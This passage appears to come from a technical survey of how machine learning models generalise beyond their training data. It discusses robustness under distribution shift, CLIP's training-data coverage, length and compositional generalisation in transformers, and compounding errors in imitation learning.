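Medical models still lose accuracy when they are used in new places. *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study, published in the *Journal of Future Artificial Intelligence and Technologies*, of a model that estimates maternal health risks from data such as age, blood pressure and blood glucose. The model's AUC fell from 0.964 on the Asian benchmark data used to develop it to 0.865 on 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria. Its calibration error, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies,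 rose from 0.045 to 0.234.

Among the third of patients with the highest blood glucose, the AUC was 0.581, lower than the overall AUC, with a confidence interval that includes 0.5, the level of guessing. The model wrongly flagged two thirds of the women in this group who were not at high risk. Rescaling the model's probabilities could improve its calibration but not the AUC, because the patients would stay in the same order. The choice of training data made a large difference in Nigeria, where models trained on one public source had an AUC of 0.920 and models trained on another had 0.816. These figures are rough, especially for the subgroups, because there were only 382 records.

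### Accuracy on the line

The networks kept almost the same ranking on the rebuilt ImageNet test set. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how common this is in *Accuracy on the Line*, using more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary test data against its accuracy on shifted data, and for many shifts the points lay close to a single line. The R² of the fit was 0.996 for 219 models on the rebuilt ImageNet set and 0.984 for 162 models on the satellite images.

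Older methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as deep networks. Training for longer, changing the size of the network or adding more data from the same distribution moved a model along the line but not off it. The divergence bounds from learning theory limit how far apart the two accuracies can be but allow any pattern within that limit, so they do not predict this regularity.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how a line could arise. Suppose that the difficulty τ of the images in a test set follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². A network with skill s classifies an image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Its accuracy on the whole set is then

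$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

The probit transform, which applies the inverse of Φ to both sides, gives an expression that increases linearly with s. This holds for both the old and new test sets, so the transformed accuracies form a straight line when plotted against each other. If σ = 1 in both sets and the new images are harder by 0.5, a network with 90% accuracy falls to 82%, and one with 60% falls to 46%. The better network loses fewer percentage points, as on ImageNet.

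Miller and colleagues prove a related result for linear classifiers and data in two round clouds, one for each class. Part of the shift moves the clouds in a random direction. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction the classifier uses, so this hardly affects accuracy. The rest of the shift brings the clouds closer together or spreads them out, which affects all the classifiers in the same predictable way. They assume that the direction of the shift is independent of how the classifier was trained and that the clouds stay round.

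The known exceptions partly fit this account:

- **Image noise.** When Miller and colleagues added ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 with noise that had the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the images themselves. The theory predicts this, since such noise makes the clouds larger without changing their shape.
- **Training on other data first.** Models that had first learned from ImageNet followed a different line on photographs from wildlife cameras, but the usual line on satellite images. One conjecture is that ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which helps with a new camera position but not with pictures that are all taken from above.
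- **Tissue from a new hospital.** Models with about 95% accuracy at the old hospitals scored anywhere from 50% to 95% at the new one. Strong data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images, reduced this variation but did not remove it.
- **Wrong labels.** Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data together with irrelevant features can reverse the trend, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on shifted data.

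D'Amour and colleagues found that results on a standard test reveal little about which training run will cope best with degraded images. This need not conflict with the line, because their runs had almost identical standard accuracy, and even a perfect line would have predicted almost no difference between them. Miller and colleagues also found some of the weakest fits on artificially degraded images.

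### Measuring robustness as distance from the line

If higher ordinary accuracy already brings higher accuracy on shifted data, a method can look robust simply because it produces a better classifier. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two effects. Let β(a) be the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a standard model with ordinary accuracy a. The effective robustness of a model f is

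$$\rho(f) = \text{shifted accuracy}(f) - \beta(\text{ordinary accuracy}(f)).$$

A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, is above the line. One version scores 63.4% on the original ImageNet test set and 56.0% on the rebuilt one. The formula that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts 1.11 × 63.4 − 20.2, or about 50.2%, so the effective robustness is about 5.8 points. This version lost 7.4 points, while a standard network of the same accuracy would have lost about 13.

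A method with positive effective robustness isn't necessarily worth using. Taori and colleagues found that networks trained to resist adversarial images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test with neighbouring video frames. However, this training usually lowered accuracy on those frames, by 8.5 points on average for one common type of network. It narrowed the accuracy gap between the two tests mainly by lowering accuracy on the original test.

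The study covered 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used some technique intended to make them robust. Resistance to artificial changes such as blur was a poor predictor of resistance to natural ones. Only training on larger and more varied data helped with several natural shifts, typically by one or two points, and it did not always help. One network trained on 300 million images did slightly worse on shifted data than its ImageNet accuracy would predict.

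### Why CLIP rose above the line

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the web and their accompanying text. The training used a contrastive loss, which rewards matching each image with its own caption instead of the captions of other images. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a banana" and chooses the best match. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the classes.

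*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under natural shifts by up to 75%. Fitting a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's own training images raised its ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but its average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly, and almost all of its advantage in effective robustness disappeared. Accuracy did not fall on the rebuilt ImageNet set, which suggests that the extra training mostly taught the model about images very close to ImageNet.

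CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested the possible causes separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022). Earlier work had already ruled out the number of training images as a cause, because training on a random subset changes a model's accuracy but not its distance from the line.

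To test whether captions improve robustness, the researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained a CLIP model on the photographs and this text, and a standard classifier on the same photographs and their class labels. Both models fell on roughly the same line relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy on new data, so learning from text alone did not make the model more robust. Starting from OpenAI's CLIP text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

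They also tested whether a network could become robust without CLIP training, using about 15 million varied Flickr images on which CLIP training does produce robust models. They first trained a network on the images alone, then taught it ImageNet's classes using the 11% of images whose text contained exactly one class name. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP, and was about as far above the line as CLIP. Changing the phrases used for classification did not explain CLIP's robustness. Contrastive losses did not explain it either, since they gave little or no benefit to models trained on ImageNet.

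Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution accounts for almost all of the effect. On this view, captions matter indirectly, because they let developers train on hundreds of millions of varied images without labelling them by hand. But the experiments don't show which property of those images is responsible. The network might learn more general features from them, or the training set might include the kinds of images that appear in the tests.

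### Removing images that resemble the tests

Tests on drawings and paintings can separate these possibilities. Such images are rare in ImageNet's training set but common on the web, so sketches may be OOD for an ImageNet network but not for CLIP.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, started with LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. They removed near-duplicates and added ImageNet's training images. For each sketch in the test set, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then removed every LAION image that was even more similar to the sketch. This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images and left a collection no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet was.

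A CLIP model trained on the remaining images scored 44.8% on the sketches, compared with 50.2% before the removal. The line for ImageNet models predicts about 14% for a network with the same ImageNet accuracy. Very similar images therefore account for about 5 of CLIP's 36 extra points. But the procedure removes individual images rather than a whole style. It would remove a sketch of a dog that resembled one in the test, but could leave millions of sketches of other things.

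*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) filtered training images by style. The team labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, ambiguous or "renditions" (drawings, paintings and other images with simplified textures). Using a classifier built with these labels, they found that at least 6.4% of the images in a collection filtered by the 2023 method were still renditions. They then used strict settings to select 57 million natural images, trained a CLIP model on these alone, and compared it with models trained on the same number of images of other kinds. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets.

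| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When renditions were excluded from training, accuracy on them fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images did not fall. Much of CLIP's apparent OOD generalisation therefore came from wider training coverage, since its training data, unlike ImageNet's, included images similar to the sketches.

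This wider coverage helps anyone who needs a model that recognises drawings, but it doesn't guarantee the same performance on images that the web doesn't contain. CLIP's developers had already found that it scored 88% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, which is less than a simple linear classifier that works directly on the pixels. A search found almost no similar images in CLIP's training data. The developers described CLIP as an attempt to make all data "effectively in-distribution", and called this a naive assumption. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) likewise found that CLIP improved on standard models under natural shifts, but generally not in the benchmark's other tests.

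### What the filtered experiments leave unexplained

On new photographs, including the rebuilt ImageNet set and ObjectNet's objects in unusual positions, the CLIP model trained only on natural images was still as far above the line as ordinary CLIP models. Renditions in the training data therefore cannot explain this part of CLIP's robustness. The explanation may again be coverage, if web photographs include more viewpoints, backgrounds and lighting conditions than ImageNet does. Training on web photographs may also produce features that work on images unlike any in the training data. Testing this would require removing, for example, every photograph of a chair from an unusual angle, and such photographs are much harder to separate from the rest of the data than drawings are.

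The 17.8% accuracy on renditions is far above chance. Some of that accuracy may come from renditions the filter missed. The classifier's precision was 98% on validation images, so roughly a million of the 57 million selected images could be ambiguous or renditions. But some knowledge evidently carries over from photographs. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to training sets of different sizes, models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on drawings.

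The largest natural training set in these experiments had 57 million images, and the models were small by the standards of 2026. Removing renditions caused proportionally about the same loss with 4 million images as with 57 million, which is some reason to expect a loss at larger scales too. Similar doubts about what the training data covers apply to language models, whose data is even harder to search.

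Another possibility is that CLIP learns what dogs look like from photographs and what sketches look like from drawings of other things, then combines the two to recognize sketches of dogs. The 2023 study did not settle whether CLIP can do this. If it can, the training data would need to cover the objects and the styles, but not every combination.

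## Longer problems and new combinations of familiar parts

Researchers cannot easily use web photographs to test whether a network can combine parts it learned separately, because nobody knows everything its training data contained. Tasks with exact rules are better suited, because researchers can generate all the training data themselves and know exactly what is missing from it. The schoolbook method of addition is the same for three digits as for three hundred, and anyone who understands "walk twice" and "jump" can work out "jump twice". A system that has learned the rule should therefore handle longer problems than it trained on (length generalisation) and new combinations of known parts (compositional generalisation).

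A system can follow the right rule and still answer long problems incorrectly. If it gets one digit in a thousand wrong, about 90% of its 100-digit answers will be right, but only 37% of its 1,000-digit ones. A sudden drop in accuracy just beyond the training length is much stronger evidence that the system hasn't learned the rule.

### Adding numbers with more digits

Language models use a network design called the transformer, which reads its input as a sequence of tokens, here single digits and symbols. Its central operation is attention: at each position, the network scores every earlier token for relevance, then averages the tokens' contents, weighting each by the exponential of its score. An average ignores order, so the network also needs a position encoding, which indicates where each token is in the sequence.

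Suppose a transformer has learned addition from sums of up to ten digits. Several things change when the numbers get longer, and 381 + 619 = 1000 shows most of them on a small scale.

In longer addition problems, the digits that must be added together are farther apart. The two digits of each column are four tokens apart in 381 + 619, and n + 1 tokens apart in a sum of two n-digit numbers. Finding the matching digit therefore requires looking back 11 tokens in a ten-digit sum and 21 in a twenty-digit sum.

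Carries can also run further. The units of 381 + 619 add up to 10, and the carry passes through the tens (8 + 1 = 9) and the hundreds (3 + 6 = 9) to create a fourth digit. With 618 instead of 619, the answer is 999. The first digit of the answer can therefore depend on the last digits of the inputs, and a transformer that writes from left to right has to settle the whole chain before it writes anything. Such chains are rare in random sums. Two random digits add up to 10 or more in 45 cases out of 100 and to exactly 9 in 10 cases, so a carry that starts in the units and passes through all the other columns this way has probability

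$$0.45 \times 0.1^{\,n-1}.$$

This is 0.45% for three digits and less than one in a billion for ten. A million random ten-digit sums would probably include no examples.

Finally, longer inputs dilute attention. If the right token scores 5 higher than each of m other tokens, its weight in the average is e⁵/(e⁵ + m). That is 91% with 15 other tokens but only 43% with 200.

### How the network encodes position

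A simple position encoding gives each position its own list of learned numbers, so positions beyond the training length have no trained encoding. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) tests this on a task where the correct output is always the token three places back. A small transformer with learned position encodings, trained on sequences of at most 16 tokens, scored 37% on sequences of 48. It was accurate at the positions it was trained on and at chance on the rest. The same network with rotary encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens, scored 100%.

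In that task the distance is always three, but in addition it grows as the numbers get longer. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that rotary encoding, which most modern language models use, has trouble with distances that never came up in training. ALiBi lowers a token's score in proportion to its distance, which helps with ordinary text but suppresses the distant digits that a long carry depends on. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026) instead draws position values at random from a wide range, up to 1,000 for some encodings, so that a longer input brings fewer unfamiliar values. It tests this method on tasks including copying, sorting and addition.

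Unfamiliar positions can't fully explain why transformers fail on longer problems. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou, Bradley and colleagues varied the position of training examples within the transformer's input window, so the network learned every position. It still did no better than chance on addition problems five or more tokens longer than those in training.

### Which algorithms extend to longer inputs

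Zhou and colleagues suggest that a transformer tends to learn the shortest program that fits its training data. They measure length in RASP-L, a restricted version of an existing language called RASP, designed around the transformer's operations. Each line of a program corresponds to at most one layer of the network. Programs can't contain loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A program may compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but it can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as halving one to find the middle of the input.

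They conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

- a single transformer can compute the right function for every length;
- a short RASP-L program expresses that function;
- the training data is varied enough that no shorter program fits it and then fails elsewhere.

The last condition is about shortcuts. For instance, when all the training examples of a counting task had the same length, the network did not generalise to any other length.

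| Task | Simple RASP-L program known? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | yes | near perfect up to length 150 after training up to 60 |
| Finding the most frequent symbol | yes | median of 50% at length 60 after training up to only 10 |
| Copying symbols that are all different | yes | perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Sorting | yes | strong at length 50 after training up to 35 |
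| Copying a sequence of two repeating symbols | no | fails |
| Addition | no | no better than chance |
| Parity (is the number of 1s odd or even?) | no | no better than chance |

The two copying tasks differ only in whether symbols repeat, but they require different methods. If every symbol is different, the network can find the current symbol in the original and copy the one after it. In a sequence such as a b a a b, the current symbol occurs more than once, so the network has to keep track of its exact position.

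Zhou and colleagues also used the conjecture to choose changes to the failing tasks. This tests it better than a table like this one, which could reflect the researchers' skill at writing programs for the tasks that happened to work. For addition, they put matching letters in front of matching digits, so that 54 + 37 became a5b4 + a3b7. The network could then find a digit's partner by looking for the letter instead of calculating a position. They also reversed the answer so that the units came first, which meant each step could work out the carry from the digits it had just added and the answer digit it had just written.

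With the letters, networks generalised to longer random sums in either order. On sums with the longest possible carries, only the reversed order worked. With that order, most runs trained on more than 40 digits solved 50-digit sums perfectly. Training on an even mix of short and long carries made the normal order work too.

Parity needed a scratchpad, which is text the model writes before its answer. A transformer can't loop through the input within a single pass, but it runs once for every token it writes, so it can do one step of the loop each time and record the result. Here it wrote the letter labelling each 1 in the input, followed by a plus or minus sign to show whether the count so far was even or odd. Most runs trained on more than 35 digits generalised to 50. But a scratchpad only helps if each step is simple for a transformer. On finding the most frequent symbol, a scratchpad that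 seemed natural to people made the task harder. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) puts the loop inside the network, applying the same layers more times to larger problems, which also improved length generalisation.

Later work suggests the conjecture is more a useful rule of thumb than a law. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether a short program makes a task easy to learn, since a large network with random starting weights mixes many computations together. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) tested seven theories of what transformers can do against actual training runs, and none matched the results. One of the theories, C-RASP, uses a similar programming language in which information moves between positions only by counting. It predicts that transformers will struggle with a task that involves following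 a chain of look-ups, but small transformers learned the task and generalised to longer inputs.

Predictions that a task would be hard were generally more accurate than predictions that it would be easy, because training may not find suitable weights even when they exist. Different tasks also needed different position encodings. Rocha and colleagues cite a study of 20,910 models by Delétang and co-authors, in which some kinds of network failed to generalise however much data and training they received. The graph networks did learn a shortest-path algorithm for graphs of any size, but their design already matched the algorithm.

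### Familiar words in new commands

The best-known early test of new combinations is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity*. It has 20,910 commands built from 13 words, and a network has to translate each into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump left" becomes a left turn followed by a jump, and "jump thrice" becomes three jumps. Lake and Baroni trained many recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then the standard design for translation.

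| Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on at most 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", a command that training showed only by itself | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", a command that training showed only by itself | 1.2% |

When the training commands were chosen at random, one network trained on only 4% of them got about 93% of the rest right. But networks that had learned "run", "run twice" and "jump" almost never carried out "jump twice" correctly.

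The network did much better with "turn left" because the left-turn action also occurs in the translation of commands such as "walk left", so it appeared in many contexts during training. The jump action occurred only in response to the single word "jump". *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) points out that this is a real regularity in the training data. The rule "jump always stands alone" fits the data as well as the rule the researchers had in mind. The network's internal representations reflected this, with "run" close to "look" and "walk" but "jump" not close to anything.

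Even the success with "turn left" was inconsistent, since one network could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". Adding combined "jump" commands to training raised accuracy on the remaining ones only gradually, to 38.3% with eight examples and 88.4% with 32. If the network had lacked only the information that "jump" is a verb like "walk", a few examples should have been enough.

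These scores come from small networks trained only on fewer than 21,000 simple commands. By 2019, an architecture with separate parts for syntax and word meanings did substantially better than other recurrent networks. Convolutional networks also did better, though *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they hadn't fully learned any of the rules. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) disputes that SCAN necessarily tests strong generalisation.

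Lake and Baroni also proposed training a network in many environments with similar rules and rewarding success in new ones. For example, each environment could be a small grammar with its own made-up words. Because "dax" might mean "jump" in one grammar and "twice" in the next, memorising its meaning would be useless, and the network would have to work it out from examples in its input. Only the rules for combining words would stay the same. This approach makes new combinations a normal part of the training distribution, and it resembles what later became known as in-context learning.

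### New proportions and new structures

Many tests of generalisation use test data that differs from the training data but don't measure how much it differs. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, built a task in which they could measure this difference. They listed about 7 million short programs, each with at most six operations such as +, × and sin. A transformer received 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs and had to write a program that computed the outputs from the inputs. Two programs were close in structure if they shared many parts, and close in behaviour if their graphs had similar shapes. For example, the programs x and x + x − x behave identically but have different structures.

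They distinguish density generalisation, which means handling the same range of programs in different proportions, from support generalisation, which means handling programs from outside the training range. To test density generalisation, they trained separate models on samples spread evenly over structures, behaviours, or both. The table gives pass@1, the share of problems that a single sampled answer solves.

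| Training sample spread over | Tested on both | Tested on behaviours | Tested on structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |
| Behaviours | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Both | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |

The model trained on varied behaviours got the best score on its own kind of test, but scored only about a third as high on the other two. The model trained on both varied structures and varied behaviours didn't reach that best score, but it scored nearly the same on all three tests.

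To test support generalisation, the researchers trained the model on the most central 80% of programs and tested it on programs inside and outside that group. Accuracy was 13.1% both inside and outside when the outside programs had unfamiliar behaviours, but fell from 18.8% inside to 13.0% outside when they had unfamiliar structures. The model could apparently use familiar structures to produce new behaviour, but was worse at producing new structures.

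Sampling more answers did not close this gap. With ten attempts per problem (pass@10), the model solved 41.6% of problems inside the boundary and 30.5% outside it. The gap grew from about 6 percentage points to 11, though it shrank slightly in relative terms. Larger models did better both inside and outside the boundary, but the gap remained.

When the training and test samples came from different distributions, the problems the model solved were on average closer to their nearest training example than the problems it failed. When both samples were diverse, nearly every test program had a close neighbour in training, and distance made almost no difference. Voigt and colleagues conclude that the model interpolates between known programs instead of composing new ones from first principles.

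That claim seems too strong for a model that still solved 13% of the problems outside the structural boundary. Programs outside the boundary may also be inherently harder, which would explain part of the drop. The largest models had only eight layers, and they wrote their programs without working through the problem first.

### A puzzle solver that fails on the easiest boards

Random training data can leave a gap where people would least expect it. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) gives an example using the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia generated a million random boards, solved each with a conventional algorithm, and trained a small language model on examples that listed the starting board and then every move of the solution.

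The model solved 99.9% of new random boards, and on 2,996 of 3,000 it made exactly the same moves as the algorithm. The puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements and training included only a million, so the model had not memorised the answers. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move away from the solution, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It did the same with a board that was already solved. It gave its initial wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

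Random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a sample of a million would probably contain none. A random draw could produce the easy board, so it is inside the support of the training distribution, but training included practically no boards like it.

Every training solution passes through a board one move from the end, so the model had learned to make that last move, but only after a long list of earlier moves, never with the nearly finished board written out at the start. A person who knows the rules would see that the two situations are the same. The model was right about scrambled boards for reasons that did not apply to the nearly finished one, and its score on random boards did not reveal the problem.

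### Reasoning steps on unfamiliar problems

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a more general counterpart of scratchpads for one task, a language model writes intermediate steps in words before it answers. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested how well such steps carry over to new problems. They trained models from scratch on problems that use two kinds of operation on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places further on in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before the answer.

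The model got every problem right on combinations it had seen. After training on three of the four possible combinations, it got 0.01% right on the fourth, which was to move the first letter to the end twice. Its intermediate string was always correct, even on these problems. The researchers explain that the model falls back on the most similar combination from training. Given ABCD, for example, it would correctly write BCDA but then replace the letters to get OPQN, instead of moving the B to the end to get CDAB.

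The opposite error also occurred when a model that had learned the operations in one order was given the reverse order. Its answers were always right, because the order makes no difference to the result, but its intermediate steps were always wrong. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, and sometimes added or removed letters to make four.

Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that a model with about 600,000 weights is weak evidence about large reasoning models. He also argues that the task is computation, not reasoning, because it never requires the model to consider alternatives or detect its own mistakes. The study's current version partly answers the objection about size by including models with up to 3 billion weights trained from scratch, and two existing language models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, that the researchers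 trained further on the letter problems. All showed similar trends.

I think the narrow training is a bigger problem than the model's size. Training on three combinations of two operations does little to make a model learn that any operation can follow any other, and it does no more for a larger model. The model quickly learned the missing combination when the researchers included it in further training, as only about 1.5 in 10,000 examples. The experiment shows convincingly that writing out steps doesn't by itself produce a general rule. It can't show what models learn from far more varied data, and Altabaa and colleagues found that pretrained language models behave differently from small transformers trained from scratch.

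### Long puzzles and programs that solve them

Evidence from large models has changed quickly. In January 2025, Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* presented many-step problems as a possible hard limit. Later that year, *The Illusion of Thinking*, from a group at Apple, reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed once puzzles passed a certain complexity. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) replied that the experimental set-up confounded this result, and called the collapse an "agentic gap" instead of a limit on reasoning. In Quanta's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI attributes the collapse to a quirk in the training of now-obsolete models, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Researchers on both sides of the dispute accept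 that failures of smaller models may not carry over to the latest ones.

A model that can write and run code also needs to carry out fewer steps itself. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs, which is more than a million for 20. A model that writes out every move could make a mistake at any of them. A program of a few lines can solve the puzzle for any number of discs, because the computer repeats the steps and doesn't become less reliable as they add up.

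*Introducing the World's Strongest Sokoban Solver* (Healey, 2026) describes a much harder case. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, and its levels often take hundreds or thousands of moves. Healey wrote none of the code by hand, but directed AI agents that wrote a solver over 14 days. It solves more levels than any published solver on both standard collections, including 24 that no program had solved before.

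A model that writes code doesn't have to apply the rule to a longer problem itself, but it still has to find the right rule and express it as a program. If it has only seen short examples, several programs may fit them but give different answers on long ones, as happened with the XOR rule and yellow pixels. Running the program on longer test cases can show that it is wrong, provided someone can check the answers.

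## Why reinforcement learning agents fail in states they have not visited

A reinforcement learning agent's actions affect what it sees next, so its inputs depend on its policy. Let $d_\pi^t$ be the distribution of states at step t if the agent has followed the policy π since the start. Averaging over the T steps of a task gives the policy's state distribution,

$$d_\pi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_\pi^t.$$

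If $C_\pi(s)$ is the expected cost of the policy's action in state s, the expected cost of the whole task is

$$J(\pi) = T\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}[C_\pi(s)].$$

The policy appears twice in this formula because it determines both what the agent does in each state and how often the agent visits that state. A new policy may therefore be better than the old one in every state the old one visited and still fail, because it takes the agent to states that the data doesn't cover.

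### How one mistake leads to more

Imitation learning shows the problem in its simplest form. An expert performs the task, and supervised learning fits a policy to the recorded states and actions. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a program that learned to steer in a video racing game from screenshots of a person's driving. Its error on held-out screenshots was close to its training error, so it wasn't overfitting. A simple linear model was also flexible enough for the task. Yet the car failed three or four times per lap, and no amount of extra training data fixed this.

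The held-out screenshots also came from the person's driving, so few of them showed the car near the edge of the road. When the program drove, a small steering error moved the car to one side, where the view was less familiar and the next error was likely to be larger. The training data had almost no examples from close to the edge.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound on the damage. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learned policy chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Until its first mistake, the learner is in the same states as the expert would be. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the error rate on the expert's states at that step. After the mistake nothing is certain, and each of the T − t + 1 steps from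 t onwards might cost 1. The extra cost is then at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\ \le\ T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t = T^2\epsilon.$$

With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, independent errors would total about 1, while this bound allows 100, which means a mistake at every step. The bound is loose at that length. A learner that never recovers from its first mistake would make about 37 mistakes on average. But its total grows much faster than the total for independent errors:

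| Steps | Independent errors | No recovery after the first mistake | Bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |

Doubling a task from 10 steps to 20 doubles the number of mistakes if errors are independent, but nearly quadruples it if the learner can't recover from a mistake. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that mistakes grow quadratically with task length in some problems, so no proof could rule out such growth for all problems.

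In tasks with discrete actions, however, such as choosing the next word of a text, the length of the task may do no harm in some situations if the agent is trained with the logarithmic loss that language models commonly use. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) cites a 2024 result to this effect.

### Labels for the learner's own mistakes

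Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which collects training data in the states that the learner reaches:

1. The expert drives, and supervised learning fits a policy to the recording.
2. The policy drives. For every state it reaches, the expert supplies the action that he or she would have taken, which goes into the data but doesn't affect the car.
3. Supervised learning fits a new policy to all the data so far, and the process returns to step 2.

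After enough rounds, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation. The data now includes views from the edge of the road and the steering that brings the car back. In the racing game, DAgger soon cut failures per lap to nearly zero with the same number of teacher examples as ordinary imitation.

The analysis by Ross and colleagues measures the error rate ε on the states that the learner visits. It also uses a number u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

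$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon,$$

where π* is the expert's policy. To see why, imagine that the expert controls all T steps, and then give the learner control of the first step, the first two steps, and so on. Each extension changes the action at one step only, in a state that the learner's own driving has produced. It adds at most u, and only if the learner's action differs from the expert's. Adding up the T extensions gives uTε.

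For a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the extra cost is at most 1 if u = 1 and at most 5 if u = 5. The bound grows linearly with T as long as u doesn't increase with T, which requires that the expert can correct mistakes within a few steps, as when a driver steers back from the edge of the road. If mistakes are irreversible, such as driving into a ravine, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

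The error rate on the learner's states also has to be low. DAgger guarantees that one of its policies will have an error close to that of the best single policy on all the states collected over the rounds. If no policy in the hypothesis class can imitate the expert both in the middle of the road and at its edge, that error stays high. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, a condition deep networks generally don't meet. Bagnell reports, however, that the method works remarkably well even where the theory doesn't apply.

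More labels can't correct every kind of failure. Bagnell describes a small aircraft that learned to fly between the trees of a dense forest nearly as well as a human pilot. It often crashed when it dodged one tree, lost sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding another. The policy received only the current image, which no longer showed the first tree. More labels for such images wouldn't help much, because the right action depends on something the image doesn't show.

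### Small errors in continuous actions

In the T²ε bound, any difference between the learner's action and the expert's counts as a mistake. When the action is a steering angle, the two almost always differ slightly, so ε is close to 1 and the bound is useless. One might expect small differences to have small effects, especially in a stable system, where disturbances die away exponentially by themselves.

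Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this hope can fail. Even if the system is stable and the expert's policy is smooth and deterministic, the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, if each step increased a deviation by 10%, 100 steps would multiply it by almost 14,000.

The proof resembles the impossibility theorems for domain adaptation in that it uses two possible worlds consistent with the same data. Each world has its own dynamics and its own expert, who keeps that world stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. Any smooth policy that imitates the demonstrations well makes small errors grow rapidly in at least one of the worlds. The argument concerns the policy, not how it was learned, so it also applies to reinforcement learning from the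 same demonstrations.

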